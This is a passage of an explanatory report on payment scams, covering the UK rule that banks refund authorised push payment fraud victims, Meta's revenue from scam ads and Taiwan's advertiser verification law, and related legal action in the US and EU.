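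## The UK rule that banks must refund scam victims

Banks can also warn a customer about a suspicious payment, or hold it while someone investigates. British banks have had a stronger financial reason to do so since 7 October 2024, when a rule came into force that makes them refund many victims of authorised payment fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimated that losses had fallen by about £73 million a year.

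The rule replaced a voluntary code that most large banks had signed. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17 per cent, excluding TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.

### What the rule covers

The rule applies to transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which moves money almost instantly, and CHAPS, which people mostly use for large or urgent payments. It protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. Victims can claim whether they meant to pay the fraudster or the fraudster redirected a payment meant for someone else.

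The rule does not cover cash, card payments, payments abroad, transfers between two accounts at the same bank, or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also excludes payments to another account in the victim's own name, unless the victim did not control that account. Disputes with a genuine seller over faulty or late goods do not count as fraud.

| Feature | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
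| Who pays | The sending and receiving firms pay half each |
| Excess | The sending firm may deduct up to £100 |
| Time to report | 13 months from the last fraudulent payment |
| Time to refund | Five business days, or up to 35 if the firm needs more information |
| Vulnerable customers | No excess, and no refusal for lack of caution, if the vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves |

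Firms can refuse a refund if the customer fell short of the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence, which means much more than an ordinary mistake. The standard requires customers to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the fraud promptly, answer the firm's reasonable questions and agree to involve the police if asked. Only the duty to consider warnings applies before they pay.

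The regulator originally proposed a limit of £415,000. The lower limit of £85,000 affected few people in the first year, according to Frontier Economics. Only 108 of roughly 157,000 refunded claims exceeded it, leaving £5.3 million unrefunded. Those numbers may rise as people discover long-running investment scams.

### One claim from report to refund

Suppose a woman hears her son's cloned voice on the phone and sends £3,000 by Faster Payments to an account at another bank. That evening she reaches her son, learns he is safe and reports the fraud to her own bank.

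Her bank has two hours to notify the receiving bank, which can freeze any money still in the account. Her bank then decides whether the rule covers the payment and whether she was grossly negligent. If it accepts the claim and deducts the full excess, it pays her £2,900 within five business days and collects £1,450 from the receiving bank.

If something such as a recent bereavement had made her especially easy to deceive, her bank might have to treat her as vulnerable and refund the whole £3,000. If the bank refuses her claim, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

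Her right to a refund under the rule depends on how she pays, however convincing the caller's voice is. She would have no claim under it if she had sent the money abroad, or collected cash and paid it in at a money-transfer counter, as Deborah Del Mastro and her husband did in California.

### Why make banks pay?

One argument for the rule is that banks can prevent many scam losses more cheaply than their customers can. Economists and lawyers use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the loss, it will spend money on prevention as long as prevention costs less than the losses it avoids.

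Suppose that scams cost a bank's million customers £1 million a year. If each customer spent ten minutes a year on precautions that prevented half the losses, they would together give up time worth £2 million, at £12 an hour, to save £500,000. If the bank could prevent the same losses by spending £200,000 on better checks, it would be the least-cost avoider. But a bank that didn't have to refund scam victims would have little financial reason to spend the £200,000.

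Several parties could prevent the same scam. The sending bank knows whether a payment is unusual for the customer. The receiving bank approved the account and can see whether money from strangers arrives and leaves within minutes. Criminals often receive and move the money through "mule" accounts, which belong to other people or which the criminals opened under false names.

Under the voluntary code, the receiving bank generally paid nothing toward refunds. In 2023, the worst-performing firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to all the money they received. Some of that gap may reflect differences in their customers, but it suggests that many firms could have done more to keep stolen money out.

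Splitting the refund equally between the two banks is a rough compromise, since it ignores which bank could have stopped a particular payment. Sometimes the customer can prevent the fraud most easily, because a ten-minute call to a relative can expose an impostor when neither bank has noticed anything odd.

Frontier Economics estimates that the rule, together with the regulator's publication of fraud figures for individual firms, costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting. That is between 80p and £1.02 for each of the roughly 55 million adults in the UK. At £12 an hour, it equals four or five minutes of each adult's time a year, far less than the minute a day that Herley objected to.

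Refunds can also be worthwhile when nobody could have prevented the fraud. Losing £50,000 may ruin one person, but a bank can spread the cost across its shareholders and customers, as an insurer would.

### The moral hazard objection

If banks cover the losses, customers have less reason to be careful. In the earlier version of Herley's test, s is the share of the harm that falls on the victim. Counting only the money, a refund reduces s from 1 to about 0.03 for the £3,000 payment.

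Suppose an urgent request for £3,000 has a 5 per cent chance of being fake. Without refunds, paying straight away would cost the customer an average of £150 in fraud losses. With a refund minus the full £100 excess, the average loss would be £5. A ten-minute call to check would still be worth making for someone who values their time at £12 an hour, because the call would take £2 worth of time. If the bank waived the excess, the customer would have no financial reason to call.

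But victims lose more than money. In a survey for the regulator, 85 per cent said the scam had affected them in the long term. About half trusted other people less, and 21 per cent felt depressed or anxious. Most people also can't have become careless because of the refund rule, since only 24 per cent of consumers knew about it in January 2025.

Carelessness seems most likely with small online purchases, where buyers know there is some risk and have little emotional involvement. One firm told Frontier Economics that customers no longer had any reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace. The excess should help, because it leaves the buyer of £150 trainers with two thirds of the loss. However, only five of the 11 firms that had followed the voluntary code's approach charged an excess, compared with nine of the ten other firms with data.

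### How Frontier measured the fall in fraud

Frontier collected data from 23 banks and other payment firms, which together handled about 95 per cent of Faster Payments. It also interviewed 25 firms and other organisations. The rule applied to every firm at about the same time, so Frontier had no control group. It compared the year from October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023, and left out the months in between because firms were already preparing for the rule.

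The researchers counted each scam in the month the victim paid, and included only those reported within six months. Otherwise, losses in recent months would have looked smaller because some victims had not yet reported them. In the 2023 data, this method captured 80 per cent of the money that victims eventually reported losing.

Losses tend to peak in summer, so the researchers used a regression, a statistical model that separates the change after the rule from seasonal changes:

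monthly losses = α + β₁ · transition + β₂ · after the rule + adjustments for June to September + error

α is the average for 2023, and "transition" and "after the rule" equal 1 in those periods and 0 otherwise. The estimate for β₂ was about −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. Changing the dates of the transition period gave monthly falls of between £5.5 million and £7 million. Scam losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent by Faster Payments.

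The number of scam payments fell from 39,600 a month to 34,700. At an average of 1.7 payments per scam, that is nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. This estimate is less certain because Frontier reports it as a simple comparison of averages. Summer months made up four ninths of the earlier period but a third of the later one, so part of the fall may be seasonal. The number of payments rose again in 2025, reaching 44,600 in June, mostly because of low-value purchase scams.

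### Did the rule cause it?

The firms with the most fraud before the rule, which stood to pay the most in refunds, generally reduced it the most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52 to 94 per cent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the biggest fall was 23 per cent, and some had no fall.

This pattern fits the theory, but some of it could have occurred without the rule. Firms that had an unusually bad year in 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and some that had an unusually good year would probably have got worse. Rates of outgoing scam payments did rise at some of the firms with the lowest rates, by as much as 64 per cent.

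Interviews provide more direct evidence. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code expected the rule to raise its losses from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm introduced new detection software, payment holds and clearer warnings, and it said the rule was the main reason for the investment. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims said the rule mainly sped up existing plans, though it also gave them a stronger reason to look for mule accounts.

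Other changes may have contributed to the fall. Regulators extended name checks to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, and a law giving banks more time to delay suspicious payments took effect three weeks after the refund rule. But fraud might have grown without the rule, especially as criminals gained better AI tools, in which case £73 million would understate the rule's effect. In its announcement, the regulator attributes the whole fall to the rule, while Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible.

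UK Finance reported that losses from the most comparable payments rose by 20 per cent in 2025, to £461 million. It counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, which for an investment scam may be long after the payment, so many of the losses recorded in 2025 came from payments made before the rule took effect.

Slow reporting of investment scams doesn't fully explain the difference. Excluding those scams, UK Finance's total for the second half of 2025 was still 21 per cent higher than for the second half of 2023, and Frontier's own data showed a similar rise when arranged by the date of the claim. Romance scams, which also take time to discover, may account for some of the difference. Losses may also have fallen sharply at first and grown again during 2025, as the number of scam payments did. If so, the average for the first year overstates the improvement that remained at the end of that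 year.

### Three different refund rates

Refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of the money customers lost in confirmed scams. Official statements about the rule also give rates of 88 and 97 per cent, which measure something else.

| Refund rate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Frontier Economics | Refunds as a share of all confirmed scam losses, including many that the rule does not cover |
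| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator's data | Refunds as a share of the value of claims that firms accepted as refundable, including the excess and amounts above £85,000 |
| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator's statement on the evaluation | Refunds for claims within the scope of the rule |

The 88 per cent figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and covers the 18 months to March 2026, when firms refunded £316 million. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, but firms judged only 301,500 of them refundable. The rate excludes the other 31 per cent. The 97 per cent figure appears in the regulator's summary of Frontier's findings, without the calculation behind it.

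The 65 per cent average is the most useful for people judging how well they are protected, because victims don't know in advance whether their claim will qualify. But refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because firms kept records differently and their customers encountered different scams.

Firms also apply the rule differently. Individual firms classed between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable. Five firms refused to refund about a fifth of the money claimed because they considered the cases disputes with genuine sellers, while others refused 2 per cent or less on those grounds. The regulator said it would consult before the end of 2026 on making decisions more consistent.

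### How strong was the test for moral hazard?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. It couldn't measure this directly, so it looked for signs of carelessness in claims and interviews.

If refunds encourage risk-taking, more people might claim again after getting their money back. Repeat claims did increase, but the increase began before the rule and did not appear to speed up afterwards. Some increase is likely anyway, because more people will have been victims twice as the records cover a longer period. The data also missed anyone who claimed from two different banks.

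Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because they judged that the customer had not been cautious enough. One firm rejected 28 per cent, while most larger firms rejected less than 1 per cent or none. One bank said it had never used this exception because gross negligence was so hard to show. Nobody tracked such rejections before the rule, so there is no earlier rate to compare these figures with.

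The rejections are even weaker evidence of how carefully people pay. The most common reason was that the customer had not answered the firm's questions about the claim, and whether someone answers those questions doesn't show how careful they were when they paid.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator's latest figures, firms rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2 per cent, for insufficient caution in the first three months of 2026, down from an average of 3 per cent over the previous four quarters. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. The fall could mean either that customers took more care or that firms had stopped trying to use that exception.

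Consumer groups told Frontier there was no evidence of widespread moral hazard, while some banks believed customers had become less careful but couldn't prove it. Both groups had an interest in the answer. The number of purchase scams, where carelessness seems most likely, rose by more than 10 per cent after the rule began. The rise could also reflect more convincing fake adverts, or criminals splitting payments into smaller amounts to avoid detection.

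Another risk is that customers could pretend to have been scammed. Firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims by value for this reason, but suspected cases at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The whole increase was at medium and large firms that had not signed the voluntary code.

The evidence makes a large rise in carelessness unlikely. Firms outside the code more than doubled their refund rate, from 16 to 35 per cent, so if refunds made people careless, careless payments should have increased most among these firms' customers. But these firms tended to have the highest fraud rates beforehand, and the firms with the highest rates saw some of the biggest falls. Any extra carelessness apparently had less effect than better controls.

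A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, especially while so few people knew about the rule. Among people who had already received a refund, 53 per cent felt confident of getting a refund in future, compared with 25 per cent of people who had never been victims. A stronger test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of customers about their right to a refund, then compare how often they and other customers went ahead with a payment after the same warning.

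### What banks changed

Twenty of the 23 firms had increased their monitoring of outgoing payments since April 2023. About 15 had changed their warnings, and eight had begun to pause risky payments. Many also looked more closely at new customers and incoming payments, and froze accounts that seemed to belong to money mules.

Confirmation of Payee, the British name-checking system, now covers about 99 per cent of Faster Payments. It could expose a false invoice if the fraudster's account is in another name, unless the fraudster has prepared an excuse for the mismatch.

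Delaying a payment gives the bank time to investigate. In difficult cases, specialist staff at some banks try to talk the customer out of the payment, which they call "breaking the spell". This can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and some customers still insist on paying.

One bank's app shows customers whether the bank is really on the phone to them, so they can identify an impostor without judging the voice. The bank introduced this feature and new detection rules at the same time, and reports of people impersonating it fell by more than 70 per cent, though the separate effects of the two changes are unclear. The check only works against people posing as that bank, but it takes customers a few seconds.

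### Do warnings work?

The evidence on payment warnings is weaker than the evidence on the rule as a whole. Firms told Frontier that they had tested different designs and matched warnings to the type of scam and the size of the payment. But the firms were reporting their own results, and the improvements usually followed several changes at once. The amount of fraud a bank detects is also a poor measure, because it can rise just because criminals make more attempts.

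Several organisations said that customers often ignored warnings or refused to believe them, especially in romance and investment scams. A short warning worked well in the Swiss phishing trial, but the employees in that trial had no relationship with the sender. A fake adviser who has spent months talking to a victim may have told them to expect the bank's warning and coached them on how to answer the bank's questions.

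Banks also cannot warn every scam victim without mostly warning people who are making genuine payments, because scams are rare. After the rule began, about 90 in every million Faster Payments were scams. If a bank showed a warning on 1 per cent of payments, and those included every scam, more than 99 per cent of its warnings would interrupt genuine payments. One firm said prevention of small, one-off purchase scams was "almost non-existent" because the payments look so ordinary.

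Extra checks can also put off honest customers. When one firm made people use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant directly from their bank account, the share who completed the payment fell by about ten percentage points. Some of those who gave up may have avoided a scam, but most were probably trying to buy from a genuine business. The refund rule gives banks a reason to pay for calls from trained staff, but these calls cost more than on-screen text, so they make most sense for large and unusual payments.

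### Where the fraud went

The rule gave firms a reason to prevent scams as well as compensate victims, although critics object that refunds don't stop fraud. A refund takes nothing from the criminal, and sending firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of claims from receiving firms, so most of the money was gone and the banks had to cover it. However, losses fell as refund rates rose, so firms refunded about the same total amount.

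A more serious objection is that criminals can switch to payments the rule doesn't cover. Personal losses to scams involving payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset just over half of the £73 million fall. Frontier could not establish how much of the increase the rule caused, though most of the people it interviewed thought criminals had changed their methods.

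The table shows how much this affects Frontier Economics' estimate of the overall benefit. Frontier Economics also included scams that victims had not yet reported, assuming they fell at the same rate as reported scams.

| Item | Benefit or cost, £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in losses | +73 |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
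| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| Total | −4 to +8 |

Without the two uncertain items in the middle, the net benefit is £17 million to £29 million. Frontier believes the true total is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown and because the table doesn't count the distress avoided by having fewer victims. The table also leaves out some costs, such as delays to genuine payments.

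Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The rule is less likely to have caused this increase, because the growth began before the regulator settled the rule's terms, and losses fell slightly after the rule took effect. Many firms also include these payments in their main fraud figures, so adding the whole increase to the table would count some of it twice.

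Scams between accounts at the same bank increased from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though most of the extra cases were small. Losses from unauthorised fraud barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so criminals don't seem to have moved to every kind of fraud the rule doesn't cover.

The gaps matter particularly for investment scams. A victim might send money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then on to a fake trading site. Banks and exchanges disagree about whether the victim really controlled the cryptocurrency account, and if they did, they have no right to a refund under the rule. Victims may also be too late to claim. The rule allows 13 months from the last payment, but Refundee, a company that helps people recover scam losses, found that investment scams took up to 18 months on average to report.

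The rule also places no costs on the online platforms and telephone companies through which criminals find most of their victims. According to the regulator's data, scams that began on platforms and scams that began with calls or texts each accounted for about 30 per cent of the money lost to authorised fraud. Banks can act only once the customer tries to pay, and by then the scammer may have spent weeks winning the customer's trust.

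## Scam advertisements on Meta and advertiser checks in Taiwan

Many investment scams begin with an advertisement. According to Fortune (2025), scammers that year used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen in Instagram ads that led people into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, sold and delivered the ads, so it had a chance to act long before any bank did.

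### Buying a scam advertisement

In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads for an impossible investment to see whether Meta would stop him. His account appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Horwitz built a flimsy website and told three advertising agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules. Each rented him an ad account for a commission and a fee of $30 or less, paid in cryptocurrency.

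He then chose the countries where the ads would run and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week. Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated variants with new pictures and slogans, which he declined. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people, and over three dozen contacted him.

Advertisers on Meta compete in an automated auction to reach users, and Meta's software selects ads to suit each person's interests. People who click on one scam ad are therefore likely to see more. This targeting helps scammers with a problem described in Herley's model, which is finding the few people who will pay.

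A viewer of the Cohen ad had little to check beyond a familiar face, an account name and a link. Meta can see an advertiser's payment details, past violations and choice of countries, as well as complaints from other users. Opening an ordinary account takes only an email address or phone number and an unverified name and birthdate, so Meta may not know the advertiser's real name. Unlike a viewer, however, it can demand proof of identity.

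The people whose faces appear in these ads may not be able to stop them either. In *Meta makes $$$ from deepfake AI scams… then fails to assist victims*, Koukoulas, the fourth most impersonated person in Australia, complains that Meta refused to take down fake videos of him. In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads from an account impersonating Canada's prime minister. One employee wrote that "current policies would not flag this account!" Meta told Reuters that it had removed the ads for other reasons.

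### What Meta's internal figures counted

Horwitz and his colleagues also obtained internal Meta documents covering about four years. The main figures measure different things, but news reports often conflate them.

| Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | Projected income from ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods |
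| $7 billion a year | Income from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
| 15 billion a day | The number of times users saw these higher-risk ads, not the number of separate ads |
| 95% | How certain Meta's automated systems had to be of fraud before it banned an advertiser |

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give Reuters a corrected figure. A Meta representative later said that "real scams" might have brought in 3 to 4 per cent of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader. That is $5 billion to $7 billion, close to the $7 billion in the documents. The $16 billion figure is a poor estimate of income from scams alone.

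The second and third figures imply that Meta earned about 0.13 cents each time it showed someone a higher-risk ad. Such ads make money only if they reach enormous numbers of people, most of whom ignore them. The documents do not give the number of victims. In a May 2025 presentation, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, but many of those scams began with messages or free listings rather than ads.

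### Why 95 per cent certainty is a high bar

Any threshold for banning advertisers weighs two mistakes against each other. If an advertiser has a probability p of being a fraudster, a ban is worthwhile when:

p × harm from leaving a fraudster active > (1 − p) × harm from banning an honest advertiser

A 95 per cent certainty threshold for banning suspected fraudsters makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster active. A ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, but a fraudster who stays active can take someone's life savings. A ratio of 19 to one is therefore hard to justify unless most of the victims' losses are left out.

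Advertisers below the threshold could keep running ads, but Meta charged likely scammers more in its auctions. Stone said that these "penalty bids" were meant to make scammers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad that still won an auction. Staff had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and Meta let some big spenders collect more than 500 strikes.

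Meta could have asked suspicious advertisers for identity documents instead. Proving its identity harms an honest business much less than losing its account, so a check is justified at a level of suspicion far below 95 per cent.

### Who earns and who loses

A platform earns money from a scam ad whether or not anyone is deceived, while the victim, or a bank that has to refund them, bears the loss. Suppose a scammer pays $1,000 for ads and takes $3,000 from the people who respond. Removing the ads early would save those people $3,000 but cost the platform up to $1,000 in revenue. The least-cost-avoider argument for making British banks refund victims could therefore apply to platforms too.

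Meta has some reasons of its own to remove scams, since, as Stone pointed out, neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. However, the documents show that staff weighed enforcement against revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from higher-risk scam ads, so a strict limit would have let the team remove less than 4 per cent of that income. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

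Fines were too small to deter Meta from running scam ads. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and according to a document from November 2024, its income from the riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could reduce these ads when it chose to. Ads for scams and banned products brought in about 19 per cent of its revenue from China. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

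### What Taiwan required

Taiwan gave platforms a stronger incentive to comply by threatening much larger fines. In 2023 it ordered them to verify people who advertised financial products, but Meta asked for more time and did not satisfy the regulators. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 put advertising platforms under the supervision of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The detailed rules require platforms to verify advertisers' identities, disclose information about them and remove fraudulent ads quickly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. TVBS News reports that the rules apply to services including Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, LINE and TikTok.

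Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, according to staff notes. If each ad brought in $1,000, the fines would cancel out that revenue even if regulators caught only one ad in 180. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rules would exceed its total profit in Taiwan, so the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

The fines that followed were much smaller. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The largest, NT$15 million (about $513,000), was for failing to disclose information about advertisers, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. According to TVBS News, another penalty followed reports of 1,763 ads, of which 1,686 lacked proper disclosure and 77 had stayed up past the deadline.

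### How far scam advertising fell in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger effects than Meta did. The ministry told Reuters in December 2025 that stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96 per cent and ads impersonating people by 94 per cent. By July 2026, its *United Against Fraud* (2026) reported falls of 99 and 98 per cent. Meta's own tests found that verifying advertisers immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it.

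| Type of ad in the ministry's scans | Peak week in 2024 | Average week in June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment ads | 77,484 | 388 | 99.5% |
| Ads impersonating someone | 38,139 | 670 | 98.2% |

The ministry compares the worst week of 2024 with an average week in 2026, which exaggerates the improvement. But even if a typical week in 2024 had only a tenth as many ads as the peak, investment ads would still have fallen by 95 per cent and impersonation ads by 82 per cent.

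A more serious weakness of the scans is that they count only the ads that the ministry's software detects. Scammers who learn which words and faces attract attention can change them, and platforms can make their ads look cleaner to a regulator. In Japan, Meta staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people used to look for scams in its public Ad Library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Reuters does not report that Meta did this in Taiwan, but the same tactic could lower a count based on predictable searches.

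Advertiser checks were only one of Taiwan's measures. The government also built an AI system to scan ads and a website where the public could report them. By July 2026, the website had received 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed 542,082 of them as fraudulent. Meta's 29 per cent figure is for the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry's figures reflect the combined effect of all these measures over a longer period. If verification had removed 29 per cent of the investment ads in the peak week, about 55,000 would have remained.

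Meta's records suggest that verification had a limited effect because verified advertisers also run problematic ads. According to one analysis, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that means twice as much per dollar of revenue, verifying every advertiser could reduce such ads by about 31 per cent on a platform that got 55 per cent of its revenue from verified advertisers, as Meta did worldwide in 2024. That is close to the 29 per cent reduction Meta measured.

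Scammers kept submitting ads in Taiwan. Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there between January and mid-July 2026, according to KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site. The Ministry of Digital Affairs puts the total since March 2024 at 10.9 million. These figures imply that removals rose from about 350,000 a month before 2026 to about 480,000 a month in 2026. The increase may be because scammers submitted more ads, perhaps with the help of AI, or because Meta caught more of them.

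Victims' losses matter more than the number of ads. According to police figures reported by KOCPC, there were 43 per cent fewer telecom and online fraud cases in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71 per cent lower. The average loss per case therefore fell by about half, which fits a decline in large investment scams. But these figures compare only two months and also include fraud unrelated to ads. They make it more likely that Taiwan's measures as a whole helped, but they don't show how much advertiser checks contributed.

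### Where the blocked advertisements went

Some scam ads that Taiwan blocked appeared in other countries instead. An advertiser can give Meta one budget for several countries. If Meta can't show the ad in Taiwan, its software spends more of the money in the other countries. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue from blocked ads was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move to those countries too.

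Meta therefore lost little money. Before the rule, about 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, violated Meta's own policies on deceptive ads or banned products. The documents do not show how much of that revenue Meta kept by showing the ads elsewhere, or how many people in other countries lost money as a result. Taiwan's figures may still be a good guide to the benefit for people there, but they overstate the benefit worldwide.

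When Horwitz placed his ads, Meta's system blocked him from showing them in Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification. He could still choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. Meta's staff recognised that only worldwide verification would stop scammers from moving between countries. They considered announcing it in 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds.

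### The costs and limits of checking everyone

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could lose it up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or another $7.9 billion at 2024 revenue. Losing revenue from scams would hurt Meta but not society, though both would lose out if honest advertisers gave up on the check or failed it.

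One verification company quoted Meta a price of at least $20 to check each advertiser. If an average scammer takes $2,000 from viewers, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a check stops 29 per cent of scammers, checking a scammer would save viewers $580 on average. At $20 each, the checks would save more than they cost if more than about one advertiser in 29 was a scammer. The share of scammers among new advertisers is probably higher than that. In 2022, Meta found that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, although the last category may include many bad products that aren't frauds. The case for checks is weaker for businesses that have advertised for years without complaints, such as a local bakery.

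Small businesses may also suffer most from mistakes. A sole trader may lose a week's orders waiting for an appeal, while a large company can call its account manager. In June 2026, Meta promised to find and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026) reports that Meta had restored nearly 90 per cent of them. These suspensions may be unrelated to advertiser checks, but they show that many honest users might need help if a check went wrong.

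Verifying advertisers also reduces their anonymity. Someone who sells from home may not want customers to know their full name, and a group that helps victims of domestic violence may have good reason to hide who runs it. A platform could check identities privately and show the public only an advertiser's country, but viewers would then have less information, and Taiwan requires platforms to show who pays for each ad. The identity documents that platforms store would also be valuable to thieves.

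Criminals can get around identity checks by using someone else's account. The agencies that helped Horwitz gave him accounts that came through larger Chinese agencies. Meta did not immediately take down those larger agencies' ads when its software flagged them. Consultants hired by Meta found that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that scammers used AI to create fake documents. Checking identity when an account opens does little to stop these methods. Meta would also have to notice sudden changes in what verified accounts advertise, such as a florist starting to promote cryptocurrency in five countries.

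Many scams don't use paid ads. Meta estimated that users encountered 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, including free listings and fake dating profiles, on top of the 15 billion scam ads. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. One of her former colleagues lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to her. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. Advertiser verification would not have prevented this loss, but he could have avoided it by phoning her before he invested.

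### Company measures and legal pressure in 2026

Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. Meta has nevertheless expanded it. In March 2026, the company said it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent, according to PPC Land (2026). EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* explains that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as small family firms. If unverified advertisers still produce twice as many bad ads for each dollar of revenue, the change would reduce bad ads overall by about 15 per cent. The reduction could be larger if Meta chose well which advertisers to check.

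Meta also began expanding to more countries a feature that warns Messenger users about suspicious chats with new contacts. In September, it acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore's police, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026).

In the United States, Reuters' reporting led two senators to call for federal investigations, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 for allegedly profiting from scams. Meta disputes the claims. The *SCAM Act*, a US Senate bill introduced in February 2026, states that some platforms have abandoned stricter verification to avoid losing advertisers. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill would require platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps to stop fraudulent ads. It would regulate the sale of ads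 instead of users' speech, partly to avoid a conflict with Section 230, which generally shields American platforms from liability for what users post.

Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Puts Meta on Notice Over AI Scam Ads* that a German court held Meta liable in September for scam ads distributed through its advertising systems. On 3 December, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam ads were shown billions of times in the EU. It criticises Meta for failing to properly assess the use of AI-generated videos of public figures and for giving users poor tools to report scams. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example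 by verifying advertisers, and to share warning signs with banks before people lose money.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the company said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year. Faisal adds that Meta removed 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, which leaves nearly 13 million that were reported first. Viewers may also have seen many of the unreported ads before Meta removed them, and the total excludes any scam ads that Meta missed.

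If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, which exceeds a year's income from higher-risk scam ads at the rate given in Meta's documents. Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission decides.

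## Laws in Singapore, Australia and the EU that divide the losses

Fining Meta for running scam ads would not repay the people who lost money. Singapore, Australia and the EU have each drawn up rules on who should repay them. Since December 2024, Singapore has required banks and telephone companies that neglect certain duties to repay victims. Australia is preparing a similar system that also covers online platforms, and most of its duties begin on 31 March 2027. The EU plans to make banks refund customers who paid a scammer posing as their bank, but its rules will probably not apply before late 2028.

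### Singapore's order of payment

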